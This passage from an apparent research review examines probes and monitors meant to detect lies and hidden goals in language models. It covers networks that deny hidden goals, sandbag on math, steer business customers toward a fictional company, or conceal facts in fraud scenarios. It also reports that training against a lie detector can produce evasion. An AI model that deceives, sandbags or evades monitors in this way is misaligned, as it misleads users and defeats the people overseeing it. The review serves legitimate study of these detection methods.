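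They first tested the probes on AI agents that were doing a job for a user while secretly carrying out a second task. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUC-ROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, at a small fraction of the cost.

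These results are useful for monitoring, but the agents had been told in their prompt to carry out the second task. The monitors couldn't see this instruction, but it could influence the activations. A network acting on its own aim would have no such instruction. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that the participants thought simple instructed deception was too easy, or too unlike real deception, to be an informative test. FAR.AI has since built *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic invented scenarios in several domains, for training and testing such probes.

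The more interesting test for foreseeing a treacherous turn used eight networks with hidden goals, seven of them from AISI. The researchers asked each network about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Each network denied having any of these goals, so only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The AUC-ROC for separating the lies from the true denials was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five networks, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and only 0.63 on the one that deliberately did badly at math in English.

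The probe caught a median of 40% of the lies at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest denials. That rate could still be enough for an audit, because auditors can ask many questions. With 20 questions, they would expect about eight flags from a typical lying network and fewer than one from an honest network. But the probe caught only 5% of the math network's lies, so 20 questions would yield about one flag. Auditors would probably need hundreds of questions to distinguish that network from an honest one.

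Reading the activations also had little advantage over questioning the network. The researchers asked the network whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the lie. This caught a median of 39% of the lies, almost the same as the probe.

### When the network doesn't know its own aim

FAR.AI built the eighth network so that the same denial would be a lie in one setting and true in another. When the prompt describes the user as a business customer, the network steers users who ask about computer chips towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It has no such goal when the prompt describes the user as a free customer.

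The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers and flagged only 2% of those to free customers. A good lie detector should do this, since the denials to free customers were true. But it creates a serious problem for an auditor who happens to ask as a free customer. The auditor will get a denial of any hidden goal, the probe will correctly find no lie, and the network will go on misleading business customers.

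The same problem would arise if a network didn't work out that betraying its developers would serve its aims until it had a real opportunity to do so. Before then, it could honestly deny planning to betray them, and even a perfect lie detector would find no lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that probes may find nothing if a malicious persona isn't active during the test.

They similarly suggest that the network that hid its math ability may not have believed it was underperforming when the conversation contained no math. When they put an example of its behavior earlier in the conversation, the AUC-ROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the score may also have risen because the network's denial now conflicted with a deliberately wrong answer in the text, and the probe had learned to recognize falsehoods that conflict with the text.

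The activations also contained more information than the probe extracted. An activation oracle, a network trained to answer questions about another network's activations, scored 0.80 on the same denials without any example of the behavior. So the probe seems partly responsible for the failure. Without independent evidence of this kind, researchers could excuse any missed lie by saying the network didn't really believe it was lying.

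### Why the tests disagree

AISI and FAR.AI seem to have reached opposite conclusions about many of the same networks, but part of the difference comes from how they measured success. AUC-ROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. If we convert FAR.AI's typical result, 40% of lies caught and 98% of honest answers cleared, we get

(0.40 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.69

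This is only slightly better than the 0.65 that AISI reported for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI set each threshold using the network's own honest denials, while AISI used ordinary chat. AISI's method is closer to what a developer could do with a new network, because using honest denials requires knowing which denials are honest.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives an example of the gap between the two measures. Its probe for false statements had an AUC-ROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%.

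The FIBS probes did rank answers better, with a median AUC-ROC of 0.91 compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The most likely reason is that their training data was more varied. AISI trained Did-You-Lie on lies about which country a city is in, which are very different from lies about a hidden goal. Performance on the agents was still improving when FAR.AI ran out of data. The complexity of the FIBS probes doesn't explain the difference, since FAR.AI's simplest probes scored 0.90.

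Training on more varied lies doesn't always help, however. Hopkins and colleagues trained networks themselves, rather than probes, to report whether they had lied. They trained on half of their kinds of lie and held out the other half for testing. The AUC-ROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out kinds, and combining more kinds in the training data didn't improve the held-out result.

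Transfer seemed to depend on superficial resemblance. A detector trained on networks that falsely denied being able to handle ASCII art also worked on networks that played chess badly on purpose, and both involve pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some networks may also have no access to the reasons for their own answers, in which case training could not teach them to report those reasons.

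### Does the signal take part in the lie?

Another explanation is that many detectors read a signal that accompanies lying but doesn't cause it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked networks from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the networks called 41 to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% normally, and the truth probes shifted in the same direction. Removing the directions that the probes read reduced the persona's effect by at most 13%, which suggests that the networks' answers didn't depend mainly on those directions.

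Backup components could explain some of this, and Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. But the result suggests that these truth directions don't meet the requirement of use, at least for this kind of answer.

Features found by sparse autoencoders have done no better. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) found that features automatically labeled "deception" rarely activated when networks lied strategically, and that steering more than 100 such features didn't stop the lying. The labels may have been wrong, but someone who relied on them would have missed most of the lies.

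*AgentDecept* took deceptive runs that Gemini had produced, replayed them through a different network, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe to GLM's activations. The probe's signal can't have been part of the mechanism that produced Gemini's deception, so it must have reflected how GLM represents deceptive text.

The FIBS probes seem to go beyond this. FAR.AI compared two networks that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and the probe separated them with an AUC-ROC of 0.995 even without their written reasoning. Nothing in the text distinguished the two, so the signal must have depended on something in the networks. But this doesn't show that the signal helps produce the denial. A network might represent that it has a goal and have separately learned to say "no" whenever it is asked about it.

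A signal that merely correlates with lying can work well for monitoring familiar lies, but it is riskier to rely on off distribution. Training can also break the correlation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that a network trained against a lie detector may become more honest or may learn to evade the detector. If it learns evasion, the detector's output provides little evidence about whether the network is lying.

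Reward hacking, in which a network earns a high score without doing the task properly, may be easier to detect. One example is writing code that recognizes the tests. Researchers can often recognize cheating by reading the code, so they can label examples without first settling what the network believes. Leon Bergen, Usha Bhalla and colleagues studied detecting reward hacking in *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations* (2026), and Hollinsworth and colleagues count it among the promising uses of probes. But a probe for cheating on code may not detect a lie about a hidden goal.

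### Deceiving people without lying

Even a perfect detector of lies would miss deception that involves no false statement. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) gave 20 networks the opportunity to commit fraud, without explicitly instructing them to, in 159 scenarios based on American court cases. A network could misrepresent something, for example by calling tests "independent" when the company had paid for them, or conceal something, such as a regulator's investigation that clients would want to know about.

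Concealment was more common. Without added pressure, the networks committed or assisted with fraud in 3.0% of cases when they advised a user, 14.7% when they drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4% when they acted on the user's behalf. A developer who tested only their advice would have badly underestimated the rate of fraud in the other two roles.

Probes can be trained to look for concealment, but it seems harder to detect than false statements. When *AgentDecept* added concealment and equivocation to false statements, the AUC-ROC fell from 0.979 to 0.943 and the share of deceptive runs caught at the 2% threshold fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. Every answer leaves out nearly all the information the network has, so a detector has to identify the few omissions that mislead. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the person receiving the answer already knows and what they are trying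 to decide.

### What manipulation is

Manipulation depends on the other person even more. The philosopher Robert Noggle defined it in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. One such ideal is that we should fear things in proportion to the danger they pose. A chatbot selling insurance might truthfully tell a nervous customer about a burglary on their street. It is manipulating the customer if it says this to frighten them into buying a policy they don't need, but informing them if it says the same thing to help them judge the risk.

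As with refusals, the mechanism depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. If we want to explain why the chatbot tries to manipulate customers, the output is a message, and the mechanism could lie entirely inside the network. It might include a representation of the customer as nervous and an aim of selling the policy. If we want to explain why customers buy policies they don't need, the output is a person's decision, and the mechanism includes the customer's fear, their trust in the chatbot and what they know about burglary, none of which can be found by studying the weights.

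*Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions* (2025) makes a similar point about deception, which it calls "intrinsically relational" because changes in the other party's trust matter. In a long conversation, the person's replies also become inputs to the network, so it might learn from them what works on that person without having represented it at the start.

### Measuring the effect on people

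*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how far networks can change what people believe. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a network instructed to argue either for or against it. The networks had their standard safeguards, but their prompts allowed them to lie. The networks could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth.

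People who talked to a chatbot promoting the conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than those who talked to one arguing against it, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. So we can't count on people to notice that a chatbot is misleading them. Later corrections reversed the damage. The false beliefs had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, but the posts improved a great deal when the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory.

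When the researchers told the networks to give only accurate information, they became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that much of their influence had come from false claims, which a lie detector might have caught. A lie detector wouldn't catch influence that came from carefully chosen true claims. The experiments also measured persuasion, not manipulation. The two differ because people can change their minds for good reasons or be manipulated into keeping a belief they would otherwise have dropped.

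*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studied persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents and found that the effect of a false claim depended heavily on the situation. In one environment, the second agent approved the first agent's request in 48% of conversations with a false claim and 16% of those without one. In another, the figures were 48% and 44%. Someone who knew only that the first agent tended to make false claims could not have predicted this difference.

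The researchers looked at 30 approvals in the second environment, all from conversations with no identified false claim. In 24 of them, the second agent had relied at least partly on an assertion about the computer system that none of the available documents covered. A detector that compares statements with the documents could not have checked these assertions. A probe might have helped if the first agent knew it was making them up.

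### What a manipulation detector would have to read

None of the lie detectors above tests for manipulation. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true, and *AgentDecept* didn't test its concealment probes on whether anyone was misled.

Some of the information a detector needs may be inside the network. The networks with a secret about gender represented something about the user and used it to choose their words. A chatbot might do the same with a customer's nervousness. Researchers could patch in the corresponding activations from a conversation with a calm customer and see whether the chatbot still mentioned the burglary. If it didn't, they would know that the customer's nervousness had influenced what it said.

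That wouldn't be enough to call it manipulation, because good doctors and teachers also choose their words to suit their listener. The researchers would need to identify the chatbot's aims, which is the same problem as before. They would also need a standard for how worried the customer ought to be, which depends on the burglary rate and the customer's circumstances, not on anything in the weights.

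Predicting whether the attempt would succeed requires evidence about people. Costello and colleagues' participants were Americans who were already unsure about a conspiracy theory. Applying the results to lonely teenagers, or to people who have confided in the same chatbot for a year, extrapolates from one population to another, as prescribing benoxaprofen to the elderly did. Complete access to the network's weights doesn't make the extrapolation any safer, because the relevant differences are between the people.
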